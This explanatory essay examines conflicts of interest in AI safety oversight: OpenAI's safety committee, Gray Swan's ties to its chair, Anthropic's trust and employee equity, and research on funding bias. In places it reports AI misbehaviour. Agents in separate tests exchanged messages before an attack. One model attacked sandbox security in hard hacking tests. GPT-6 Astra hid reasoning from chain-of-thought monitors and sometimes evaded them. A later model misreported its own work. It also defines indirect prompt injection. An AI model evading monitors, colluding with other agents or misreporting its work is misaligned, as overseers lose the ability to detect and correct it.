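This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management wants, and it weakens Weissman's objection. Even Not For Private Gain counts OpenAI as complying with this commitment. But the coalition notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. A two-month delay to a flagship model would cost OpenAI far more than a two-day wait for a missing test result. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked them for much.

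The nonprofit has a financial interest in the outcome. CalMatters (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of the business after the restructuring, a stake worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation plans to spend the money on causes such as curing diseases, so halting a release could reduce the funds for its own charitable work. This is an institutional conflict of interest even if no director personally owns a share. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the Foundation's independence and received no reply.

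In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI had promised Delaware a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and shortly before the deadline it appointed Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

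### The committee's information and staff

As chair of the SSC, Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and any further safety information it shares with them, so he doesn't have to ask management for each document. But he depends on managers to recognise a problem and tell the board about it.

Warnings may not have reached the SSC before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that AI agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these events. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its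 investigation.

Directors with other jobs need staff to follow up such signs. OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree about how much. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that anyone worked full-time on oversight for the SSC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive.

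Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the SSC's role. Still, his answer fits the lack of oversight staff.

Borrowed employees would not fully solve the problem either, because they would return to managers whose work they had examined and might own shares in the company. A small staff hired and paid by the Foundation would be more independent. It could check the company's reports against the underlying data and investigate complaints, such as the letter the committee received from dismissed safety researchers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin also helped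 produce Not For Private Gain's report, so his view is not independent of the coalition's.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the committee's hardest known case. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating but judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The company had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

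In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks to see if they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

But Astra was also harder to supervise. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This makes the encouraging results somewhat less reassuring, because a model that can hide its reasoning could also hide misbehaviour.

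The SSC, which can overrule the company's thresholds, exists for such trade-offs. Astra went on sale, so the SSC did not block it. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in either of these accounts of the launch, so it is unclear from them whether the committee formally approved the release, asked for stricter conditions or caused part of the delay. Kolter's testimony does not resolve this, because he gave it almost four months earlier.

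The later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is no clearer evidence of the committee's influence. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", partly because of how it reported to users on its own work. She was referring to the company's own standards, and management may have withheld the model before the committee had to.

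### Kolter's other posts

When it appointed Kolter, OpenAI (2024) listed among his qualifications his posts as chief expert at the engineering group Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, and his former job as chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. It did not mention that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a fact he states on his own website. The omission matters because founders usually own shares in their company, while an adviser may only receive a fee.

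His salary from his main job, at Carnegie Mellon, does not depend on OpenAI's launches, which probably makes it easier for him to refuse one. Bosch makes car parts, tools and household appliances. It may buy or build AI for them, but it doesn't compete with OpenAI's main business.

Gray Swan is a more serious concern. It sells tools that test and protect AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran robustness evaluations of its flagship model "in collaboration with Gray Swan". The evaluations covered *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and obey. A company co-founded by the SSC's chair therefore helped produce safety evidence about a model his committee could stop.

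Gray Swan has also worked with a rival, Anthropic. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it credited Gray Swan with developing and running one of the model's prompt injection tests.

If Gray Swan wants more work from OpenAI, Kolter has a reason not to anger OpenAI's managers. He may also find it awkward to question a test that his own company helped to run. As chair, he learns confidential details of OpenAI's weaknesses, which could be valuable to a firm selling protection to OpenAI's competitors. But stricter safety demands would bring more business to companies like Gray Swan, so his interest does not always favour a release.

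Kolter's expertise is a good argument for having him in the post anyway. In 2023, his research team found automated ways to get past the safeguards of large language models. People with this skill often work for companies that build or test AI, and a committee without them would have to rely on OpenAI's staff to explain the evidence. Calvin, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed "a good choice".

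How serious the conflict is depends on how much of Gray Swan the chair owns, what OpenAI pays the company, and whether he steps aside when the committee considers Gray Swan's results. OpenAI promised California "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the chair must step aside or how OpenAI handled the conflict. Gray Swan's work on Astra does not show that he judged the model wrongly.

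Another member, D'Angelo, also has a business interest. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. A company that resells access to OpenAI's models gains from early access to better ones, so his interest favours release more plainly than Kolter's does. The coalition counted six of the Foundation's ten directors, not including Nakasone and Seligman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

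### Dan Hendrycks and the sale of a stake

Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, faced a similar conflict. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. Critics pointed out that such a law could bring customers to Gray Swan. In July 2024, Hendrycks announced that he would divest his stake and continue to advise the company without pay.

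He has also said that he took a salary of one dollar and no shares as a safety adviser to xAI, Musk's AI company, and that he accepted one dollar to advise Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests.

Divestment removed Hendrycks's most obvious financial reason to support the bill, but not his ties to former colleagues or his wish to see a company he had helped to found succeed. Unpaid advisers may also soften their criticism of a company to keep their access to it. These interests are weaker than a shareholding whose value rises with sales, but they are harder to regulate.

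The comparison with Kolter is limited because Hendrycks was campaigning for a law that elected politicians would decide on, and his opponents could answer him in public. Kolter helps make decisions in private that only a few people can review. Under the National Academies committee's criteria, his greater discretion is a reason for stricter rules. OpenAI could have kept his expertise and removed much of the conflict by requiring him to sell any shares in Gray Swan.

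### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from ordinary shareholder pressure. The Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic announced in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's SSC, was one of the first trustees.

The trustees' power is large but indirect. A majority of the board can replace the chief executive, but the Trust, unlike the SSC, has no right to halt a particular release. The trustees normally learn of a release decision only after management has made it. To stop the launch, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule management, or appoint new directors who would, and the launch could happen before they managed either.

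Anthropic's case for the design is that directors of public benefit corporations must consider the public, but usually only shareholders elect them. Shareholders could therefore replace a director who puts safety first with someone who promises higher profits. The Trust gives people who don't gain from those profits a say in who serves, so a director risks less by accepting a costly delay.

Anthropic also treated the Trust as an experiment that might go wrong, so it allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Founders and other shareholders could together dissolve the Trust. This protects the company from trustees who act foolishly, but it also lets people who would lose money from a cautious decision remove the body behind it. Needing a large majority makes this difficult, especially if the founders stay loyal to the Trust. But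 the founders own shares too, so the Trust would most need their support when giving it would cost them the most money.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 that inventive corporate governance cannot by itself contain the profit motive in AI companies. The episode supports him to some extent, since OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the decision against opposition from employees and investors. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they used their legal power to reshape the board, because the company would still need its researchers and its investors' money.

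Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and critics expect the listing to test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). The listing may increase commercial pressure because it brings in investors who never agreed to the founders' ideals, although they bought their shares after the Trust was in place. It may also make the Trust harder to dissolve quietly, because a public company has to hold such votes in the open.

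The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic have almost opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's Foundation can appoint every director of the company and halt a release through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it owns a large stake in the company, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but they are less directly involved in release decisions.

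### Councils that only advise

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has neither kind of power. The company formed it in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT and the video app Sora affect the emotions and mental health of users, particularly teenagers. Its members include David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, and David Mohr of Northwestern University. Most have their main jobs outside the AI industry, so they depend less on OpenAI than its own safety staff do.

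Outside advisers may still have interests in the subject they advise on. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychology professor at Hunter College, co-founded Arcade Therapeutics and creates digital games for mental health. People may turn to either a game or a chatbot when they feel anxious, so her company could gain or lose from what OpenAI builds. OpenAI disclosed her role at Arcade Therapeutics when it introduced her as an adviser.

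OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises regular meetings and describes advice the company had already used. Before the council was formally set up, OpenAI consulted some of its future members about new parental controls. They helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents their child may be in distress. This advice was useful, but it concerned a feature OpenAI had already chosen to build, and following advice to withdraw a popular feature would cost the company more.

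OpenAI can refuse the council's advice, since it makes the final decision in every case. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," it wrote. It did not state in the announcement whether it pays the members, what they may publish, or whether it must explain a refusal. These terms affect how much the members can achieve without formal power. Members who may speak freely can warn the public or resign in protest, and OpenAI has to consider that before it ignores them. If their contracts keep the advice secret, the public will hear only about the suggestions that OpenAI accepted.

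## Pay and company shares

Unlike most members of OpenAI's well-being council, the scientists who build and test the models work for AI companies, which pay them partly in shares. Their wealth therefore rises and falls with the value of the company whose products they judge.

### Options, stock units and vesting

Anthropic grants shares to its staff in two forms. An *option* is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. A *restricted stock unit* is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, such as a period of service.

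Vesting is the schedule on which these awards become the employee's own. Someone who leaves early normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest. A safety researcher who holds shares loses money when the share price falls, and can also lose any unvested shares by resigning or being dismissed for displeasing a manager.

Small share grants can become very valuable. The German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) lists what investors paid per share in funding rounds, adjusted for a later share split: 26 cents in 2021, $3.00 in early 2024 and $58.90 in early summer 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (Weinberg, 2026), an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vested. When employees joined can affect the value of their shares more than their rank does, so the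 safety staff who have known Anthropic's models longest probably have the most money at stake.

Before a company lists on a stock market, its staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered people with at least two years' service the chance to sell back up to 20 per cent of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a larger sale in April 2026, open to current and former employees among other holders, about 180 million shares were sold at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

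These sales let scientists reduce their conflict of interest, but anyone who sold $1 million of shares in April gave up stock worth $3.2 million at November's offer price.

### Anthropic's listing and the $232 billion estimate

Anthropic set an offer price of $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Five days later they briefly fell to $80.01.

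News reports put Anthropic employees' holdings at $232 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) shows how to calculate this figure from the prospectus. On 30 September, there were 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 each, these 2.8 billion shares are worth about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

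The arithmetic is right, but the result isn't quite what employees own. It doesn't subtract the exercise price of the options, which averages $2.91 each and totals about $5 billion. It includes unvested awards and probably some that belong to former staff, who are not among the 5,300. It leaves out shares that employees bought earlier by exercising options and still own.

Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) says the $232 billion estimate excludes Anthropic's seven co-founders. This is almost entirely correct, because the founders mainly hold ordinary shares. But each founder also holds 2,185,400 options and 639,500 stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the two pools in the prospectus include these awards, about $1.6 billion of the estimate, or less than 1 per cent, belongs to the founders.

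The estimate excludes the founders' ordinary shares. Each founder had more than 240 million shares before the listing and sold 3,378,378 in it for about $280 million. Kaplan, the chief science officer and former Responsible Scaling Officer, kept a stake worth $19.8 billion at the offer price. Christopher Olah, who leads interpretability research (working out what happens inside a model), kept about the same, as did Dario Amodei, who shares the final say on whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate.

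The mean of $44 million overstates what a typical employee has, because a few very large holdings pull it up. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million. If this is right, the median employee has only a little over $10 million.

Hill's figures come from a model because Anthropic did not disclose individual holdings. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, but it counts just vested equity and assumes a slightly lower company value. Anthropic did not respond when Reuters asked about the estimates, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

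### When employees may sell

After a listing, a *lock-up* usually stops insiders from selling their shares for three to six months. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day. They may sell up to another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first results since the listing. Those results will cover the last quarter of 2026 and the full year, and Mint expects them early in 2027.

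After that, most employees must schedule their sales in advance under a *10b5-1 plan*, named after a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule. The employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. The rule requires at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Employees can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarter's results. Other large technology companies usually ban trading at sensitive times and require plans only from senior executives.

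The founders have to wait longer. They can sell up to 29 per cent of their locked-up holdings from about May 2027 and the rest about six months later, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

The scheduled sales make insider trading harder, because a researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model can't sell shares before the public hears of it. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could also let executives speak more openly to staff about sensitive matters.

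But under the same rules, the researcher's money stays in the company while they decide what to do about the flaw. A fixed sale date may also create a new incentive. Someone whose shares will be sold on 1 June has a reason to want good news announced before that date and any delay announced after it. Spreading the sales over many dates would weaken this incentive.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety researcher has vested shares worth $10 million at the offer price and sells 10 per cent of them on the first day. A few weeks later, she must advise whether to delay a model for more tests. She expects the delay to lower the share price by 10 per cent before the first results. The numbers are illustrative and ignore tax and unvested shares.

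| Part of her holding | Value at $83 a share | Value after the delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold on the first day (10%) | $1.00 million | $1.00 million in cash | None |
| Available to sell after the first results (35%) | $3.50 million | $3.15 million | $0.35 million |
| Left for scheduled sales (55%) | $5.50 million | $4.95 million | $0.55 million |
| Total | $10.00 million | $9.10 million | $0.90 million |

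After the first-day sale, she still holds $9 million in shares, so advising a delay costs her $900,000, only $100,000 less than if she had sold nothing. She may recover some of the loss if the price rises again before she sells the rest.

Ordinary market movements can cost her more than the delay would. Between the close on 19 November and the low on 24 November, the same $9 million of shares would have lost about $1.9 million. But she could not have prevented that fall, and she can avoid the cost of the delay by advising against it.

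The same 10 per cent fall would cost Kaplan nearly $2 billion. It is hard to say whether losing that much would influence him more than losing $900,000 would influence the researcher, since Kaplan would still have almost $18 billion.

The example depends heavily on the assumed fall in the share price. Investors might hardly react to a short delay, or might welcome it as a sign of care. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and hurt the share price, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The share price may therefore already reflect some of the cost of future caution.

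### Incentives for speed and caution

Critics of share-based pay at AI companies can point to the $900,000. Shares reward people who help a launch happen on time, and options can strengthen this effect. A fall in the share price from $83 to $74.70 would reduce the holder's gain by about 10 per cent on an option with the average exercise price of $2.91, and by 34 per cent on one with an exercise price of $58.90. A recent recruit with options at the higher price could be more sensitive to a delay than a colleague who joined years earlier, although the colleague would probably lose more money.

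Defenders of paying researchers in shares reply that shares also lose value after an accident, so a researcher whose savings depend on the company has a good reason to prevent one. On this view, a salary alone would give her less reason to do so.

The reply is partly right, but the two incentives are rarely equal. Suppose the delay would prevent an accident that would halve the share price. The researcher would lose $900,000 for certain by delaying and $4.5 million if the accident happened. If she cared only about money, she would favour the delay only when the chance of an accident was above 20 per cent. This threshold does not depend on the size of her holding. Even if the accident made the shares worthless, the threshold would be 10 per cent, far more risk than most people would accept from a product that could cause serious harm.

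She also can't lose more than her shares are worth, however many people the accident hurts, and she may have sold them before it happens. Longer lock-ups would make her bear more of the loss from harm that comes late, but would also leave more of her money exposed to the next delay. No rule about when she can sell removes both problems as long as she owns the shares.

Anthropic has tried to protect its decisions from shareholders. Besides the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it has created Founder LLC, a company through which a majority of the seven co-founders controls 50.1 per cent of the votes on important matters. New investors therefore can't easily force a launch by voting against management. But this doesn't reduce the financial incentives of the founders or their staff.

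On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*, 2026). But former employees and others who know the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

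### Wealth and the freedom to resign

Money can also make a scientist more independent. A researcher who has already sold $1 million of shares can risk arguing with her manager, because if she loses the argument she can leave without first finding another job. A colleague who depends on each month's salary has less freedom to argue, even if he owns no shares that could bias his judgment.

This applies to wealth that has vested. Option holders at Anthropic had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. According to NDTV Profit, the service condition on the restricted stock units had not been met on the day of the listing. At the offer price, these figures imply that roughly $140 billion of the employees' awards, about three-fifths of the total after exercise costs, still depended on their staying at the company.

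According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that few people leave Anthropic, because they understand what leaving would cost them. Low turnover may also mean that people like their work or believe in the company's mission. At least one researcher, Jacob Coxon, left despite the cost, resigning in September before his equity had vested.

As more awards vest, employees will forfeit less by leaving. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, raised the possibility that many would go. This could both help and harm safety. Researchers who can credibly threaten to resign have more influence over a release, but if the most worried ones do resign, colleagues who are less worried or have more left to vest will make the next decision.

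### Pledges to donate

Many Anthropic employees intend to give away part of their wealth, and the company encourages this by adding shares of its own. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic gives three more for each one. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic matches them one for one. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

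A pledge to donate weakens the most obvious motive for biased judgement, personal gain. If Kaplan keeps his promise, charities would bear about $1.6 billion of the nearly $2 billion loss from a 10 per cent fall in the share price. But the pledge doesn't make the stake any smaller. Someone who cares deeply about a charity may want the share price to rise as much as someone who wants a bigger house, and may feel better about wanting it.

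The company's match can even enlarge the stake. Suppose the researcher in the example joined early and pledged half of her $10 million in shares before selling any. With Anthropic's contribution, the charity would have $20 million in shares and she would have $5 million. If neither had sold any, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the charity $2 million and her $500,000. She would have less to lose personally, but the causes she supports would lose twice as much as her original holding would have.

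Selling the donated shares promptly would end this exposure, though the lock-up may prevent a prompt sale. Some donated shares also stay under a founder's influence. Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to *donor-advised funds*, charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to spend the money.

The donations could spread the conflict of interest to other organisations. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities are already preparing for gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI staff. Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available and treats AI as one of the gravest risks. If some of the gifts go to groups that scrutinise AI companies, those groups' budgets will partly depend on the companies' share prices.

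### Pay at OpenAI

Less is known about the holdings of OpenAI's staff. The best figures come from financial data that the company showed investors in the summer of 2025. *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* (Hindustan Times, 2025) reports the Wall Street Journal's analysis of the data. OpenAI's stock-based pay that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, or about $6 billion in total. After adjusting for inflation, the average per employee was 34 times that at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI declined to comment.

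OpenAI's $1.5 million average is the cost of one year's stock pay, whereas Anthropic's $44 million covers awards from several years at the 2026 offer price, so the two figures aren't comparable. Weinberg's example, in which $1 million in options grows to $66 million, shows how much the two measures can differ. Pay also varies among OpenAI employees. In August 2025, the company gave some research and engineering staff special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, after Meta had tried to hire its researchers with very large offers.

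OpenAI expected its stock-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030. It also told staff that it would drop a rule requiring six months of work before any equity vested. A safety researcher who objects to a launch in their first few months at the company may therefore have less to lose by leaving. But vesting protects a critic only if the company cannot take the shares back, and OpenAI used to threaten to take them back from some departing employees.

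## Studies of how paid ties affect scientific judgement

A shareholding gives a scientist a reason to judge a product favourably, but that reason may not change the judgement. Medical researchers have spent the longest trying to measure how often it does. Most clinical trial reports declare who funded the trial, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have therefore studied the effect of company money by comparing trials that received it with trials that did not.

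### Company sponsorship in medicine

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, to find out whether studies of drugs and medical devices favoured the product more often when its maker had sponsored them. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*.

| Measure | Risk ratio, industry-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
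|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The confidence interval for harms includes 1, so those data are compatible with no difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

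The reviewers found no sign that industry studies used worse methods, which could have explained the difference. The two groups of studies did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing the next assignment, following patients up and reporting the planned outcomes. Industry studies did better at blinding, which keeps the people involved from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checklists for bias miss whatever causes the difference.

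A checklist can miss a trial's choice of comparison. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind cannot show whether a competitor's drug works better.

Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, which could explain part of the difference without any bias. A comparison of existing trials can't rule this out. But this choice of trials would not explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

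The size of the effect also varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discussed a survey of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 that had mixed funding or no industry funding. In surgery, five studies found a link between industry sponsorship and positive results and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*.

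Most of this research examines who paid for a study, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company has a personal stake. Ahn and colleagues (2017), cited by Bosten and Kleinberg, studied a more similar situation and found that positive trial results were more likely when the lead investigators themselves had financial ties.

### Industry ties in AI research

AI has no comparable body of studies, though there are several counts of how many AI researchers have ties to industry. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still listed the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgements as a subject for future research.

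For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a wider count, they added professors whose graduate studies one of these companies had helped fund, or who had ever worked for one, even as a consultant or intern.

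| Group | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, as a share of everyone | Any financial tie, where known | Any financial tie, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty (267) | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Faculty working on AI (135) | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Faculty with a paper on AI ethics (49) | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The 97 per cent figure represents 32 of 33 ethics researchers. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share could be anywhere from 65 to 98 per cent. Among researchers whose funding was known, those who wrote on ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI researchers in general. The figures therefore give little reason to think that companies singled out ethics, but they do show that few ethics researchers at these universities had no ties to the industry.

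Abdalla and Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers in response to reports linking smoking with lung cancer. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986, it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive. The companies could steer a field towards questions that did not threaten them without falsifying any results.

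The tobacco comparison is a useful warning about how funders can distort research, but it is weak evidence that technology companies have done so. Litigation released documents that revealed the tobacco companies' intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies, and they do not claim that these companies set out to distort research. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. They note that Google, too, treats funding as a reason for doubt when it suits the company. Google questioned the work of a campaign group that had criticised it because Oracle, a rival, funded the group.

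Bosten and Kleinberg found that more than a quarter of natural language processing papers from 2000 to 2024 had an industry author. They downloaded the papers from the field's main archive and classified the authors' affiliations using company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". The industry share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36 per cent in 2022. It was 35 per cent at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18 per cent at workshops. Companies alone produced 2.68 per cent of all papers, so most of the conflicts counted were collaborations with academics. The method misses professors who consult for a company but list only a university.

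*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from less than 2 per cent in 2015 to more than 11 per cent in 2020. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Company money may be narrowing the questions researchers ask, or people with access to the same large computers may simply be working on similar problems.

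Affiliation counts show exposure to a conflict of interest but do not measure its effect. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a better design, which would compare the same authors' work before and after they join a company.

### Developers' results and outsiders' results

Comparing what developers and outsiders report about the same model comes closer to measuring an effect of paid ties. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, so no comparison was possible for those pairs.

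Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. In a broader count of all pairings with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2 per cent. These gaps do not show that developers inflate their models' scores, because the threshold does not account for which side scored higher or for random variation. Most of the data also measure models' capabilities rather than their safety.

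Outsiders often can't find out why the scores differ. For 180 pairings that both developers and third parties reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the third parties supplied 16.6 per cent of them. The two sides may also have tested different versions of a model. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), outsiders mainly test models after the company has added safeguards, whereas staff can also test the version without them.

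*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found almost no sign that AI companies report flattering scores. It compares models' performance on benchmarks that leading companies report with their performance on benchmarks that the companies do not. The estimated difference was only 0.12 units on the study's capability scale, which was not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large, general bias in capability scores, but it does not show how companies handle safety results, which can delay a launch.

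In one comparison, AI developers reported on their models' social impacts in much less detail than third parties did. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 later sources, nearly all from third parties. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how specifically it covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers searched for outside papers about these subjects, while a release report has to cover the whole model. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not whether its findings are right.

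Their ten interviews with developers give a better idea of motives. One interviewee at a for-profit company called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies left out environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. The sample is small, but the interviewees are insiders describing a commercial influence on their own industry's reports.

The best example of a disagreement over safety is between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. It gave METR unpublished material to check the argument. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still be very low. The disagreement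 shows that well-informed people can interpret much the same evidence differently, but a single case can't establish that Anthropic's financial interests caused the difference.

### How bias arises without dishonesty

Lundh's co-author Lisa Bero and her colleagues list several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from how its question is framed to "spin" in its conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Few of these require anyone to lie, and research at an AI company could similarly be biased even if its scientists are honest, because of the questions and tests they choose, how they interpret ambiguous results, or whom the company hires and retains.

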